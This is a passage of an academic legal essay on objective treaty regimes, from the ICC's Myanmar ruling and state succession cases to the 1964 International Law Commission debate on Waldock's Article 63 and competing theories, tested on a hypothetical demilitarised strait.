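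Practice has been cautious too. When the Security Council imposed sanctions on Rhodesia in 1966, it required members to comply but only urged non-members to do so, referring to the principles in Article 2. Switzerland replied that the sanctions did not legally bind it, but took its own measures to stop traders from using Swiss territory to evade them. The Court did not cite Article 2(6) either in its 1971 passage on non-members, although the clause would have been the obvious authority if the judges had thought it bound those states.

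The dispute has lost most of its practical importance because the UN now has 193 members, and the ban on force binds the few remaining non-member states as customary law.

### The International Criminal Court and Myanmar

The 1949 reasoning reappeared nearly seventy years later in a case about the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction. According to the court's *Decision on the "Prosecution's Request for a Ruling on Jurisdiction"* (2018), the prosecutor asked in April 2018 whether the court could deal with the alleged deportation of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, from Myanmar to Bangladesh. Bangladesh is a party to the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the court, but Myanmar is not. The judges invited Myanmar to comment, but its embassy in Belgium refused to accept the papers.

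On 6 September, two of the three judges decided that the court could exercise jurisdiction (International Criminal Court, *ICC Pre-Trial Chamber I rules that the Court may exercise jurisdiction*, 2018). They also declared, in words borrowed from the 1949 opinion, that the court had objective personality. Vagias writes in *Case No. ICC-RoC46(3)-01/18* that they affirmed this personality "unequivocally" towards states outside the Rome Statute. The third judge, Marc Perrin de Brichambaut, declined to take part in any ruling at that stage, in a dissent issued with the decision (International Criminal Court, 2018).

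The comparison with 1949 is weaker than the borrowed wording makes it seem. In 2018 the Rome Statute had 123 parties, a clear majority of the world's states, but China, India, Russia and the United States were not parties. Since the 1949 judges never said how many states are enough, the majority of the judges in 2018 could treat 123 as sufficient without having to defend the figure.

Jurisdiction rested on the fact that part of the alleged crime happened in Bangladesh, the American Society of International Law (ASIL) reported, so the claim to personality did not decide the case. The deportation was complete only when people crossed a border, and they crossed into a state that had accepted the court. If soldiers had driven the same villagers from one part of Myanmar to another, Bangladesh's membership would not have helped the prosecutor. The judges accepted that personality did not give the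 court automatic jurisdiction over everyone.

Individuals from Myanmar may therefore face trial under a treaty that their country never joined. This is a serious consequence, but it follows from a state's ordinary power over crimes committed on its territory, which Bangladesh had allowed the court to exercise. Myanmar itself acquired no general duty under the Rome Statute to hand over suspects or evidence. The court could only invite it to cooperate and, as the returned papers show, an invitation may achieve little.

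### Boundaries that outlive their treaties

The cases about land begin from an agreement between neighbours. In a 1955 treaty of friendship, Libya and France, which then ruled Chad, recognised the frontiers set out in a list of older agreements. Either side could end the treaty after twenty years. Libya later occupied the Aouzou Strip, a band of desert in northern Chad, and denied that any agreed boundary existed. In Libya/Chad (1994), the International Court of Justice held by sixteen votes to one that the treaty had fixed the boundary and that the strip lay on Chad's side.

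The Court added that it did not matter whether the treaty was still in force. A boundary established by treaty remains even if the treaty ends. Otherwise, a border would reopen whenever the treaty that set it expired. The rule concerns how long a boundary lasts, and it is little evidence that treaties bind outsiders, because Libya had signed the treaty and Chad had taken France's place. Other states must also treat the strip as Chadian, but only in the way they must respect any country's territory.

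### What passes to a new owner

When A sells its island to D, the answer depends on the law of state succession, which covers what happens to treaties when one state takes over responsibility for a territory from another. The main text is the 1978 Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties. Its key provisions on land, Articles 11 and 12, come from the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Succession of States in respect of Treaties with commentaries* (1974).

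Under the draft, a newly independent country is generally not bound by its former ruler's treaties. Articles 11 and 12 make exceptions. Under Article 11, a succession does not affect a boundary established by treaty, or the rights and duties that go with the boundary. Article 12 applies the same rule to duties about the use of territory, including limits on its use, if a treaty created them for the benefit of another territory, a group of states or all states. The duties must attach to the land, not merely to the state that made the promise. If the ban on troops attaches to A's island, D may not build barracks there.

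The International Law Commission explained that a successor state like D is not, properly speaking, a third state, because the treaty was already legally connected to the territory before the territory changed hands. D therefore can't simply rely on its lack of written consent under Article 35. This fits the two precedents on which the Commission relied most, the Free Zones judgment and the 1920 jurists' treatment of Finland.

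In an older case, Belgium broke away from the Netherlands, and the great powers insisted that it had inherited Dutch duties concerning frontier fortresses. Belgium questioned whether a treaty it had not joined could bind it, but in a later treaty it apparently accepted that it had taken the Netherlands' place with respect to some of the fortresses. Like Finland, Belgium is therefore an imperfect example of a state bound against its will.

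Decolonisation produced sharper disputes. In 1921 Britain gave Belgium a perpetual lease of port sites in Tanganyika for one franc a year, because the new colonial borders had cut Belgian-run territories off from their natural harbour at Dar es Salaam. Shortly before independence, Tanganyika said it would treat the lease as void. Its leader, Julius Nyerere, argued that Britain had governed only for a limited time and could not bind the land for ever. Congo, Rwanda and Burundi, by then also independent, claimed to have inherited Belgium's rights.

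The Commission noticed that Nyerere had attacked Britain's power to grant the lease and had not relied on the clean slate. He therefore seemed to concede that a proper grant would have passed to Tanganyika. Tanganyika took a harder line on the Nile. A 1929 agreement with Britain let Egypt veto upstream works that would harm Egypt's interests. Tanganyika refused to consider itself bound at all because it saw the veto as incompatible with its independence, while Egypt maintained that the agreement was still valid.

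Military bases were a separate problem. In 1941 Britain leased sites in the West Indies to the United States for 99 years. As independence approached, the Americans concluded that they could not insist on the leases without drawing criticism, and both sides accepted that the bases would need a new agreement. The 1978 conference addressed this problem by adding a paragraph to Article 12 that excludes foreign military bases. Under the convention, a successor state may therefore inherit a ban on bases but not a duty to host one.

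The International Law Commission admitted that neither precedents nor scholars gave clear criteria for deciding which duties attach to land. It wanted to keep the category narrow, and thought there had to be "something in the nature of a territorial regime". Several governments opposed the articles, some because they feared the rules would protect colonial borders based on invalid treaties. The Commission responded with a separate article that preserved every argument about a treaty's validity.

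The convention has been in force since 1996, but only about two dozen states have joined. Article 12 became much more important in 1997, when the International Court of Justice held in Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros that it reflected customary law. The case concerned a 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing environmental dangers, and in May 1992 announced that it was ending the treaty. Czechoslovakia broke up at the end of that year. Hungary argued, among other things, that the treaty could not have survived once Czechoslovakia ceased to exist.

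The Court held that the 1977 treaty had created a territorial regime for part of the Danube, so Slovakia had become a party to it on 1 January 1993. Hungary objected that Article 12 protects only rights and duties attached to territory, not the treaty that created them. The Court answered that the drafters had chosen that wording to cover regimes whose treaties had already ended, and that a treaty still in force would also bind the successor.

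The case supports objective regimes less than it first appears, because Hungary, the state that wanted to end the treaty, had signed it. Slovakia, a successor state, wanted the treaty to continue, and the Court held that it still bound them both. The Court noted that the treaty affected the interests of other users of the Danube, but did not impose any duty on them.

### What the two lines of cases share

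In both groups of cases, a treaty had created an organisation, fixed a border or attached a restriction to land, and the judges treated the result as no longer wholly dependent on the original bargain. McNair's comparison with a conveyance explains the effect on outsiders. When somebody buys a house, the neighbours have to deal with the new owner although they took no part in the sale, but they don't have to help pay the mortgage. Similarly, C must accept that the UN can bring claims and that the Aouzou Strip belongs to Chad. These facts establish who holds which rights, while C's own duties of conduct come from other law.

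None of these rulings clearly imposed a new duty of conduct on a state with no link to the place or institution. Libya and Hungary had signed the treaties the Court applied to them, South Africa had accepted its mandate, and Chad and Slovakia had succeeded earlier parties. The non-members in the Namibia opinion are the only plausible exception, and general law better explains whatever duty they had.

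B could therefore use the succession cases against D if D built barracks on the island. If C landed troops at A's invitation, B would have to rely on the Namibia opinion against C, but that opinion concerned a state that had no right to be in the territory, whereas A owns its island.

Antarctica fits neither line of authority. The Antarctic Treaty's original signatories fell far short of the vast majority of states that the Court relied on in 1949, and the unclaimed sector has no owner to pass on a restriction.

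## Why does the Vienna Convention say nothing about objective regimes?

C's position would be much clearer if the Vienna Convention had an article on objective regimes. In June 1964 the International Law Commission debated one that Humphrey Waldock had drafted as Article 63. It would have bound C to the island's demilitarised status unless C objected within a fixed time. Most members wanted to delete the article, but they gave different reasons, so it is hard to tell what its omission from the Convention means.

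### Fitzmaurice's general duty to respect

Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British lawyer, attempted a rule before Waldock did. The International Law Commission appointed him in 1955 as its third special rapporteur on treaties, the member who prepares drafts for the others to debate. In his fifth report, in 1960, which covered the effects of treaties on outside states, he proposed a general duty to respect regimes of this kind. Every state would owe the duty under general international law, so nobody would need to show that a particular outsider had consented.

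It is unclear whether "respect" means only that the island's status is opposable to C, or also that C must refuse A's invitation to land troops.

Eduardo Jiménez de Aréchaga of Uruguay made this distinction in the 1964 debate. He accepted that states should not disturb lawful situations that others have created by valid treaties. But he based that duty on the principle of non-intervention, and thought it went too far to conclude that the obligations in the treaties bound outsiders.

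Waldock, who replaced Fitzmaurice in 1961, wrote in his commentary that he could not support a general duty to respect objective regimes or a general right to invoke them. He tried instead to base the duties of states outside the treaty on their consent.

### What Article 63 provided

The article had four paragraphs. The International Law Commission's *Compte rendu analytique de la 739e séance* (1964), the French record of the main debate, contains the members' detailed comments on each.

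Paragraph 1 defined the treaties concerned as those whose parties intended to create a regime in the general interest for a particular place, such as a territory, a river, a waterway or an area of sea or seabed. Every state with territorial competence, meaning legal authority over the place, had to be a party or to have consented. Waldock's commentary required this consent to be express, although the draft article did not.

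Waldock's article left out treaties that lay down general rules of law, cede territory, fix boundaries or found international organisations. On cessions, Antonio de Luna of Spain remarked that it would be absurd for an outsider to insist that a state was still responsible for land it had given away. The article mentioned the seabed, but Erik Castrén of Finland understood from the commentary that this meant only the seabed under the territorial sea, the coastal belt that belongs to a state, and not the seabed under the high seas.

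Under paragraph 2, a state outside the treaty could accept the regime by consenting, expressly or by implication. It would also be presumed to have accepted the regime if it did not protest or otherwise show its opposition within a set period after the treaty's registration with the United Nations.

Under paragraph 3, an outsider that had accepted the regime would have to observe the treaty's general obligations and could exercise the general rights it gave. Castrén found both phrases imprecise and thought the commentary did little to explain them.

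Under paragraph 4, the parties could not amend or end the regime without the assent of the states that had accepted it and had a substantial interest in how it worked. Castrén asked who would decide objectively whether a state's interest was substantial enough.

Suppose A and B had made their island treaty under these rules. A owns the island and signed, so the condition about territorial competence is met. If the treaty served the general interest and C did not protest in time, C could not land troops even if A later invited it. In return, A and B could not cancel the ban without C's agreement if C had a substantial interest in it. In that respect Waldock offered outsiders more than the 1920 jurists had offered Sweden, since they thought the parties could together abolish the Åland ban without asking Sweden.

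But if C protested in time, the regime would not bind it. The Soviet Union's protest in 1920 would therefore have kept it outside the Svalbard regime. The Antarctic Treaty took effect in 1961, so even a twenty-year protest period would probably have ended before Malaysia began its challenge in 1982. Antigua and Barbuda could not have protested for most of that period, because it became independent only in 1981.

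Waldock expected everyone to agree that new states could claim an existing regime's rights on the same terms as other states, but he thought it might be harder to make them accept duties, such as protecting minorities.

### The article's few supporters

The Commission's members sit as individual experts, not as delegates of their governments. Alfred Verdross of Austria approved of the draft in principle. He cited the Antarctic Treaty, in which a group of states had created a demilitarised regime that would apply to all states unless they protested. He argued that the article rested entirely on consent and so was not revolutionary.

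De Luna also approved of the principle, and pointed out that many treaties made within the UN's specialised agencies already treated silence as acceptance. But he disliked this method. Some national laws treat an official's failure to answer an application as an answer. This is meant to protect citizens from slow administration, but he thought it often became a trap. He also worried that governments would see the article as approval of rule by the great powers. He would accept the article only if the Commission supported it unanimously or by a very large majority.

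Shabtai Rosenne of Israel gave the fullest defence. He argued that states could already create by treaty a situation valid towards everyone, and that international life required this power. He would have welcomed a real system of international legislation, provided it always protected the minority. He observed that most of the members lived in countries where a parliamentary majority made laws for everyone, and that people did not usually regard this as the majority imposing its will. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because C, unlike the losing side in a parliament, had no vote when A and B made their treaty.

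Even Rosenne wanted changes. He read paragraph 3 as covering states that had used a regime's facilities and therefore had to follow its rules. That reading works well for a canal, but it would not cover a state that had never used a demilitarised island, the case where a special rule would matter most.

### Great powers and colonial memory

Twelve members wanted to delete the article or leaned that way. Jiménez de Aréchaga made the most complete case against it. He thought the main danger came from combining two paragraphs, one that treated silence as acceptance and another that attached duties to acceptance. Together they could give a group of states something like legislative power over the rest of the world, and he expected the great powers to use it most.

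He noted that almost all the examples in the works of McNair and the French jurist Charles Rousseau came from the Concert of Europe, the nineteenth-century system in which the great powers settled questions among themselves. He accepted that states might legislate for others in exceptional cases if they represented the great majority of the international community, as they had when they wrote the UN Charter. The International Court had reasoned in much the same way in 1949, but Article 63 did not require such a majority.

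Some writers had justified objective regimes by arguing that certain powers act as a de facto government, and that the regime they create becomes binding if they can enforce it. Mustafa Yasseen of Iraq objected that this theory explained what had happened without justifying it. He thought the article might give the impression that the Commission wanted to help states set themselves up as such a government.

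Several members saw this as recent history. Radhabinod Pal of India said that the old practice came from a time when a few European powers made up the international community. Since then, colonised peoples in Asia and Africa had sought their independence, and the community had changed completely. Abdul Hakim Tabibi of Afghanistan said that countries in his region knew from experience that some states had used these regimes to obtain wider rights than the state with real authority over the territory.

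Grigory Tunkin of the Soviet Union recalled that the great powers had dominated rule-making for rivers such as the Danube and the Congo, sometimes excluding the countries on their banks. Waldock's draft would have prevented that abuse, because it required the consent of the states with territorial competence. It gave less protection against the abuse Tabibi described, because a weak government may sign under pressure. Other states outside the treaty would have had only the right to protest in time.

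### The burden of reading every treaty

The rule on silence attracted the most practical criticism. Jiménez de Aréchaga argued that it would require every foreign ministry to study all other states' treaties and decide whether each might create an objective regime. Its country could acquire duties by accident if the ministry missed one, and even when it noticed one, it would have to protest formally, which other governments might take as unfriendly. States would much prefer the existing position, in which they could ignore other countries' treaties until they had a reason to respond.

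Ángel Modesto Paredes of Ecuador added that a state might be silent because it did not know what the others had agreed. Tabibi thought officials already struggled to keep up with the mass of documents from international organisations. Rosenne supported the article but pointed out that the UN could take up to twelve months to publish a treaty after it was registered, and that registration did not entitle other states to study the text before then. C's time to protest could therefore start long before C could read the treaty.

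The International Law Commission did accept silence as consent in some settings. Its 1966 draft provided that a state accepts another state's reservation, a condition attached to joining a treaty, if it raises no objection within twelve months of being notified. But that rule applies to states that have already agreed to the treaty, and each of them receives notice. Under Article 63, a state that had never agreed to the treaty would have had to find out about it on its own.

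### Was the article redundant?

José María Ruda of Argentina opposed the article on more theoretical grounds. He thought an outsider's duties could be explained in three ways. The parties had made something like legislation, custom had made the rules general, or the outsider had consented. He thought the international community was not developed enough for the first explanation, and Waldock had not chosen the second. That left consent, which another draft article already covered, so he concluded that Article 63 was only a special case and could be deleted.

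At that stage, Article 62 dealt with duties and rights that outsiders accepted, and Article 64 with treaty rules that became custom; they were the forerunners of Articles 35, 36 and 38 of the Vienna Convention. Yasseen and Jiménez de Aréchaga agreed that these provisions were enough. Gilberto Amado of Brazil argued that the article on objective regimes repeated Article 62 if outsiders' duties came from their consent, and belonged to a different subject if they came from legislation. States bargained hard over treaties in their own interest, he said, and it defied common sense that a state could acquire duties from a bargain in which it had no part.

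Rosenne denied that Articles 62 and 63 overlapped. Article 62 concerned a particular state or class of states, whereas Article 63 concerned any state with an interest in the place. Liu Chieh of China also thought the subject was different, but unlike Rosenne, he wanted to delete Article 63 because the situations it covered were so politically charged.

Some members argued for deletion because they thought existing law already covered the cases. Liu's position matters when interpreting the outcome because he wanted to leave the cases alone even though he thought existing law did not cover them.

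Herbert Briggs of the United States, who chaired the meeting on 5 June, had no doubt that objective regimes existed. He attributed them to custom, even where they began with a treaty, and thought Waldock wanted to speed up a slow process. He suggested a much more general article, under which a state outside the treaty could be bound if it had accepted the regime expressly or through its conduct. This would have removed the deadline for protest and most of the burden on foreign ministries. But merely staying away from an island would have been very weak evidence that a state accepted the island's regime.

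Milan Bartoš of Yugoslavia rejected Waldock's text but proposed a different basis for some regimes. He argued that the states along a river have the legal authority to regulate it, so outsiders had to follow the navigation rules that the 1948 Belgrade Convention laid down for the Danube. This authority explains why a foreign ship must obey local rules, but it doesn't extend to what an outsider does elsewhere.

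### What Waldock said in reply

Waldock thought some of the criticism exaggerated. He said that the article would never impose duties without the consent of the states concerned, and that the Commission perhaps let memories of the Concert of Europe influence it too often. His critics doubted that silence was real consent, and he did not answer that objection directly.

Waldock's better argument was that deleting Article 63 would leave some treaties uncovered. A revised Article 62 could deal with treaties that gave rights of passage across land, rivers or sea routes, but not with those that demilitarised or neutralised territory. He regarded treaties about peace as especially important, and said he had written Article 63 with them in mind.

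A rule about accepted rights will not bind C to respect a demilitarised island, because such an island, unlike a canal, usually offers an outsider nothing to use. Waldock filled this gap by attaching consequences to C's silence.

He also wanted a faster route than custom. His example was again the Antarctic Treaty. All the states that claimed territorial competence there had taken part in the conference, and he was sure the parties meant to create an objective regime for the continent. He said it would be unacceptable for a state outside the treaty to treat Antarctica as *res nullius*, land that belongs to nobody and that the first taker can claim.

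C did roughly this when it built its base in the unclaimed sector and claimed the land around it. Waldock had identified a real problem, but the result he wanted depended on the article most of his colleagues were rejecting. He conceded that if they deleted the article, state practice and the development of custom could perhaps deal with demilitarisation and neutralisation.

Liu was not convinced that conditions had changed as much since the nineteenth century as Waldock believed. Waldock answered that he was not being utopian. The article took account of what states actually did, he said, and it was the organisation of the international community that had changed.

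### From deletion to silence

Senjin Tsuruoka of Japan suggested asking Waldock to revise the article in light of the debate. He argued that important questions such as Antarctica were sometimes settled outside the UN, and that the Commission should try to help with them. Tunkin thought it illogical to ask for a new draft when the great majority did not want one.

When the discussion resumed on 8 June, Waldock said that most members recognised that such cases existed but did not want a provision about them. On 24 June the International Law Commission (1964) took up its drafting committee's four articles on outsiders, which did not include Article 63.

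The Commission still had to explain the omission to governments. In July 1966, its draft commentary described the theory of objective regimes as controversial and its recognition as "premature at the present stage of the development of international relations", according to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 891st meeting* (1966).

Briggs asked for a sentence saying only that the Commission had left the question aside. Bartoš also wanted a change, because he disliked the implication that there was a theory for the Commission to "recognise". Briggs probably had a different concern. He had said in 1964 that objective regimes undoubtedly existed, and calling their recognition premature would have cast doubt on that. Waldock offered a version that both could accept.

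The International Law Commission explained in its published commentary that it had left the question aside because a rule recognising objective regimes created directly by treaty "might be unlikely to meet with general acceptance". It added that the articles on rights for non-party states and on custom provided a legal basis that "goes as far as is at present possible".

### Does silence mean rejection?

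The first argument that the Convention rejects objective regimes is that Article 34 applies to treaties in general, with no exception for treaties about places. The Commission considered such an exception and left it out after hearing the arguments. It also said that the remaining articles went as far as was then possible, which suggests that the law offered no other way to bind states that hadn't joined a treaty. On this view, the consent rule already settles the question.

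The Vienna conference strengthens this reading. Delegates there added the words "in writing" to Article 35, which moved the text still further from Waldock's rule on silence.

The other reading relies on the reason the Commission gave, which was a prediction about what governments would accept, not a finding that objective regimes did not exist in law. Rosenne had argued in 1964 that governments should judge political acceptability and that the Commission's task was to state the law as it was. The Commission left the question aside because it expected too little support, and so avoided the legal question he wanted it to answer. The replacement of the word "premature" also suggests that the Commission did not want its commentary to settle the theory either way.

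Leaving a subject out of this draft did not generally mean that the International Law Commission rejected it. The Commission also left out the succession of states and responsibility for breaches, because it planned to study them separately. The closest parallel is a proposal about treaties that give rights or duties to individuals. Members disagreed about whether it belonged in the law of treaties, and Waldock withdrew it. Its absence does not mean that a treaty can never give an individual rights. The parallel is imperfect, because opinion was much more one-sided against Article 63, and the Convention does have a general rule about states outside a treaty.

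The Convention's preamble also affirms that customary law continues to govern questions the Convention does not regulate, and Article 38 allows treaty rules to become binding as custom. A supporter of objective regimes can therefore argue, consistently with the Convention, that custom itself recognises a special status for some places, though the Convention provides no evidence that it does.

The Commission rejected Waldock's presumption that a state outside a treaty consents to duties by failing to protest, but it did not reject the whole idea of objective regimes. Many members who opposed the article accepted that some arrangements had come to apply to all states, though they disagreed about why. But the debate gives little support to the view that two states can bind a third merely by making a treaty. Waldock himself denied that states have that power, as did the whole Commission in 1966.

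*Treaties Establishing Objective Regimes*, a chapter on the Convention, leaves more room for such regimes outside the Convention, arguing that these treaties may affect outsiders even when they do not express customary rules. In its view, once a regime that matters to the whole legal order governs a situation, outsiders lose the absolute freedom they had before but do not become parties. That effect would have to come from general international law, since Article 34 prevents the treaty from producing it alone. A state that has lost some of its freedom does not necessarily owe every duty in the treaty, so C would still need to know which freedoms it had lost.

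## What could make such a regime binding on outsiders?

Lawyers who believe in objective regimes agree more about the examples than about why an outsider should have to obey. In 1986 the German jurist Bruno Simma sorted their explanations into three groups. Rayfuse (1999), in *The United Nations Agreement on Straddling and Highly Migratory Fish Stocks*, later used these groups to test a fisheries treaty. Some lawyers, like Waldock, look for an exception within the law of treaties. Others hold "public law" theories, under which some states can occasionally legislate for all. A third group relies on how outsiders behave after the treaty is made, which may create custom or amount to acceptance.

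The Vienna Convention largely rules out the first explanation, because it lets a treaty impose duties on an outside state only with that state's consent. Two further explanations don't fit Simma's groups well. One relies on the powers of the states that own the territory concerned, and the other on a general duty to respect other states' lawful arrangements. Some writers combine several of these explanations.

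To illustrate the differences, suppose states A and B own opposite shores of a strait and agree by treaty to demilitarise it. Neither may have forts or naval bases on its shore. Ships of all countries may pass, but warships must give a week's notice and may not stop.

Four states stay out of the treaty. The first, the protester, objects in the first month and repeats its objection every year. The second, the silent state, makes no comment for twenty years. The third, the user, regularly sends warships through, always giving notice and never stopping. The fourth, the buyer, acquires part of B's shore and plans to build a fort there. A then changes its mind about the treaty and offers the protester, the silent state and the user naval bases on A's shore. B objects to the fort and the bases.

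### States that legislate for others

Under the public-law theory, some matters need one rule for everybody, and because the world has no legislature, only a treaty can make it. Eckart Klein, a German jurist who wrote a study of such treaties in 1980, called them "surrogates for a general legislative power". According to Simma's summary, Klein required the parties to intend to serve the general interest and to claim the power to settle the matter for everyone.

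The theory is most persuasive where one state's refusal to comply would defeat the treaty's purpose. A single foreign base could control the whole strait, so a ban that binds only A and B may be worth little to either. The theory would also be more persuasive if every naval power with an interest in the strait had joined the treaty, because two small states acting alone would have trouble claiming to make law for all the others.

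Supporters disagree about what else the theory requires. Some look for a group of states that takes the lead, and for lasting acceptance that spreads beyond the treaty's parties. Surya Subedi, who defends objective regimes, thinks that neither a general interest nor the participation of most states is always necessary. Because the criteria are so unsettled, an outsider could hardly tell when other states had made law that binds it.

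Rayfuse's fisheries treaty, the 1995 United Nations agreement on fish stocks that migrate or straddle national waters and the high seas, is a good test because few treaties have a stronger claim to bind outsiders. Under Article 8, only states that join the regional organisation managing a stock, or agree to apply its rules, may fish that stock. More than 105 states took part in the negotiations, which were open to all states, and most of the text refers to "states" rather than "states parties". Francisco Orrego Vicuña, a Chilean jurist, suggested that the agreement had created an objective regime.

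Rayfuse concluded that the fishing agreement had not become binding on outsiders. Several delegations had objected strenuously to parts of the text as the conference ended. Japan had worried that the word "states" might affect countries outside the agreement, and the chairman replied that the provisions would apply only to parties. Article 33 also tells parties to encourage others to join, which would be unnecessary if the agreement already bound them. Rayfuse also questioned the agreement's fairness, since it tended to protect those already fishing and newcomers would find it hard to get a share. Critics of the great powers had similarly complained in 1964 that states which legislate for others tend to look after their own interests.

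Rayfuse considers the older idea of great-power legislation outdated, because all UN members are equal under the UN Charter. Some writers now give the legislative role to the United Nations instead. Subedi argues, with some caution, that the Security Council could impose a territorial settlement that is valid for all states. If the Council imposed the regime on the strait, the protester would have to comply if it was a UN member, but its duty would come from the Charter, in which members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Schweisfurth reports a similar argument that aggressor states in the UN have consented in advance to measures taken under the Charter.

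### Silence as acceptance

The acquiescence theory still requires consent but allows weaker evidence of it. If an outsider knows about a regime, has good reason to object and doesn't, the parties may treat its silence as agreement. Rayfuse gives the example of a fisheries organisation whose members board an outside state's vessels on the high seas. If that state doesn't complain, it has probably accepted the organisation's authority, at least over that kind of inspection.

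The silent state in the strait is a much weaker case. Nobody has boarded its ships, and it may never have thought about a base there, so it had little reason to protest. The user's conduct shows more acceptance, but mainly of the rules of passage. Giving a week's notice is poor evidence that it would refuse a base if A offered one.

Article 35 of the Vienna Convention requires an outsider to accept duties expressly and in writing. Martín López (2010), in *Estudio sobre los regímenes objetivos en el derecho de los tratados*, notes that tacit acceptance conflicts with this rule. Christine Chinkin, who wrote a book on third parties in international law, calls the insistence on writing "excessively formalistic", because states also bind themselves in other ways, such as by unilateral declaration. Her criticism of the rule is fair, but silence, unlike a declaration, is often not a deliberate act.

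A 1999 fishing dispute shows how hard it is to interpret even an outsider's active compliance. In July, an Australian air force plane spotted two South African trawlers about four nautical miles outside Australia's fishing zone. They were catching orange roughy, a deep-sea fish that Australia and New Zealand had agreed to stop taking from that part of the high seas. South Africa had no part in that agreement, but Australia insisted that no other state could let its vessels fish the stock. After tense exchanges, South Africa changed the ships' licences and they left.

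South Africa may have accepted that the two countries could manage the stock for everyone. But a toothfish stock straddled the edge of its own waters, and Australia's argument would help South Africa keep foreign boats away. It may also have hoped to negotiate a share of the roughy. Rayfuse calls the incident promising but ambiguous.

### Custom that grows from the treaty

On this explanation, other states follow the model set by A and B's treaty, come to regard it as law, and are then bound by custom, though the treaty itself never bound them. According to Martín López, Ronald Roxburgh reached this conclusion in 1917 after studying many of the classic examples. The explanation requires no special power to legislate, and Article 38 of the Vienna Convention expressly allows for it.

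It is hard to prove that a treaty rule has become custom, and in 1969 the International Court of Justice warned against concluding so lightly. Maurice Mendelson, another international lawyer, observed that treaties are almost always made to depart from existing custom, and Rayfuse infers that anyone claiming a treaty binds everybody has a heavy burden of proof. A ban on bases in one named strait would be especially hard to establish as a general rule. Most countries never wanted bases there, so the fact that they didn't build any would be weak evidence that they accept the ban as law.

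Contrary practice also counts. After 1995, boats from countries outside the regional organisations kept fishing in nearly all the regulated areas. Rayfuse takes this as a sign that many states didn't believe they had to accept the rules.

Even a well-established custom would probably not bind the protesting state. Most lawyers accept that a state is exempt from a customary rule if it objected persistently while the rule was forming, unless the rule is peremptory. The silent state would also be exempt under the stricter view that custom binds only those states that have recognised it.

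### What the owners can do

The theory of territorial competence bases an objective regime on a state's power to regulate its own territory and to limit its own powers there. Schweisfurth accepts the underlying condition that a regime for a place requires its sovereign's participation, so a regime for the Panama Canal needs Panama to take part. The Polish lawyer Anna Wyrozumska argued that states give part of their territory a special legal status when they restrict their authority over it for the benefit of others.

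This works best against the buyer, which is in the same position as D, the later owner of the island. In Chinkin's view, a new sovereign takes over the territory as the treaty has defined it, so the question is one of territorial competence, not treaty law.

The other three outsiders must obey A's and B's lawful rules inside the strait, just as foreigners obey local law elsewhere. But if the strait joins two parts of the high seas, customary law already lets foreign warships pass through in peacetime, and A and B can't remove that right by agreeing between themselves. The protester could therefore refuse to give a week's notice if the requirement restricted that right.

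The theory is harder to apply to A's offer of a base, because A is now using its territorial competence against the regime. A supporter could argue that A transferred part of its authority to B, as a landowner might transfer a right over land, and so can no longer offer a base, but lawyers have never generally accepted such servitudes between states. Schweisfurth also explains that under the Vienna Convention a treaty is valid even if it contradicts an earlier one, although making it is wrongful. A's agreement with the protester would therefore be valid, and B's claim would be against A.

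Territorial competence can't explain a regime for a place that no state owns. Martín López takes nearly the opposite position and would use the term "objective regime" only for such places, including Antarctica and the deep seabed. He thinks the term is unnecessary where a territory has an owner, because other states have nothing to object to, so the strait wouldn't qualify. He argues that only one set of rules can operate in an ownerless place, so those rules must apply to everyone.

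It doesn't follow that any particular group of states may write those rules. Martín López partly concedes this when he says that the Antarctic Treaty's founders relied more on their strong position than on legal right. He proposes changing the law for future regimes. Negotiations on such places would be open to all states, and the resulting treaty would need wide support. In return, silence would count as consent, and a regime could go ahead despite protests from a small proportion of states.

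### A duty to leave lawful arrangements alone

Fitzmaurice offered his general duty of respect as an alternative to any theory that relied on "some mystique attaching to certain types of treaties". The duty covers only lawful acts that do not infringe the outsider's legal rights, and he thought international order would break down without it. Governments behave this way much of the time, dealing with one another's borders, unions and alliances without having consented to them.

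In the strait, the duty applies to all four outsiders, including the protester. They must accept that A and B may keep their shores free of bases, and can't treat the ban as a wrong done to them. The regime is therefore opposable to them. But if the notice rule restricts a right of passage they already had, they needn't accept that part.

The duty probably doesn't require anyone to turn down A's offer. An outsider that builds the base helps A break its promise to B. But under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible only if the act would also have been wrongful for the helper to commit. The outsider never promised B anything, so that condition normally isn't met. Fitzmaurice's duty could stop the base only if "respect" included a duty not to help the parties break their treaty. Every outsider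 would then have to observe the ban, so this seemingly modest duty would have much the same effect as legislation.

Martín López doubts that even its modest form is an enforceable duty. In his view, outsiders remain free to complain about such a treaty or refuse to recognise it, and good faith requires them only to tolerate it.

### Combining the grounds

A single explanation rarely accounts for why a real regime binds outsiders. The owner of the place agrees, shipping companies follow the rules, other governments keep quiet, and after fifty years few people can separate these influences. McNair already combined them in his 1961 treatise, arguing that the treaty at first binds only its parties, and that time and the acquiescence of others then turn a partly factual situation into a legal one.

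In *Le traité sur l'Antarctique comme traité objectif*, Chan-Tung combines the grounds differently, with the parties using lawful pressure to get outsiders to accept the regime. In the strait, B might offer the protester cheaper pilotage or close its ports to the protester's navy. But combining the grounds doesn't help bind a state to which none of them applies.

Chinkin's list of exceptions to the consent rule is more open-ended. It includes acquiescence, a special legal principle that outweighs the rule, and situations that displace treaty law altogether. Rayfuse suggests that food security, environmental protection or fairness to later generations might outweigh the consent rule in fisheries. Such principles could apply to a state that objects, but in 1999 Rayfuse found too little state practice to show that they had.

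### How the four outsiders fare

The table shows what each theory would require if it were sound. "The ban" means the ban on forts and bases, and "passage rules" means the requirements to give notice and not stop.

| Theory | Protester | Silent state | User | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public law | The ban and passage rules on the strictest version; nothing on Klein's | The ban and passage rules | The ban and passage rules | The ban and passage rules |
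| Acquiescence | Nothing | The ban, if it knew of the treaty and had reason to protest | Passage rules; the ban only with further evidence | The ban, if it took the shore without reserving its position |
| Custom | Nothing, if it objected while the custom was forming | Any terms that have become custom; on the stricter view, only those it has recognised | The same, with better evidence that it recognised the passage rules | The ban, under the customary rule on duties attached to land |
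| Territorial competence | Lawful local rules in the strait; may accept A's base | Lawful local rules in the strait; may accept A's base | Lawful local rules in the strait; may accept A's base | The ban on its own shore |
| Duty to respect | Must treat the regime as lawful; may accept A's base | Must treat the regime as lawful; may accept A's base | Must treat the regime as lawful; may accept A's base | Must treat the regime as lawful; the ban needs another basis |
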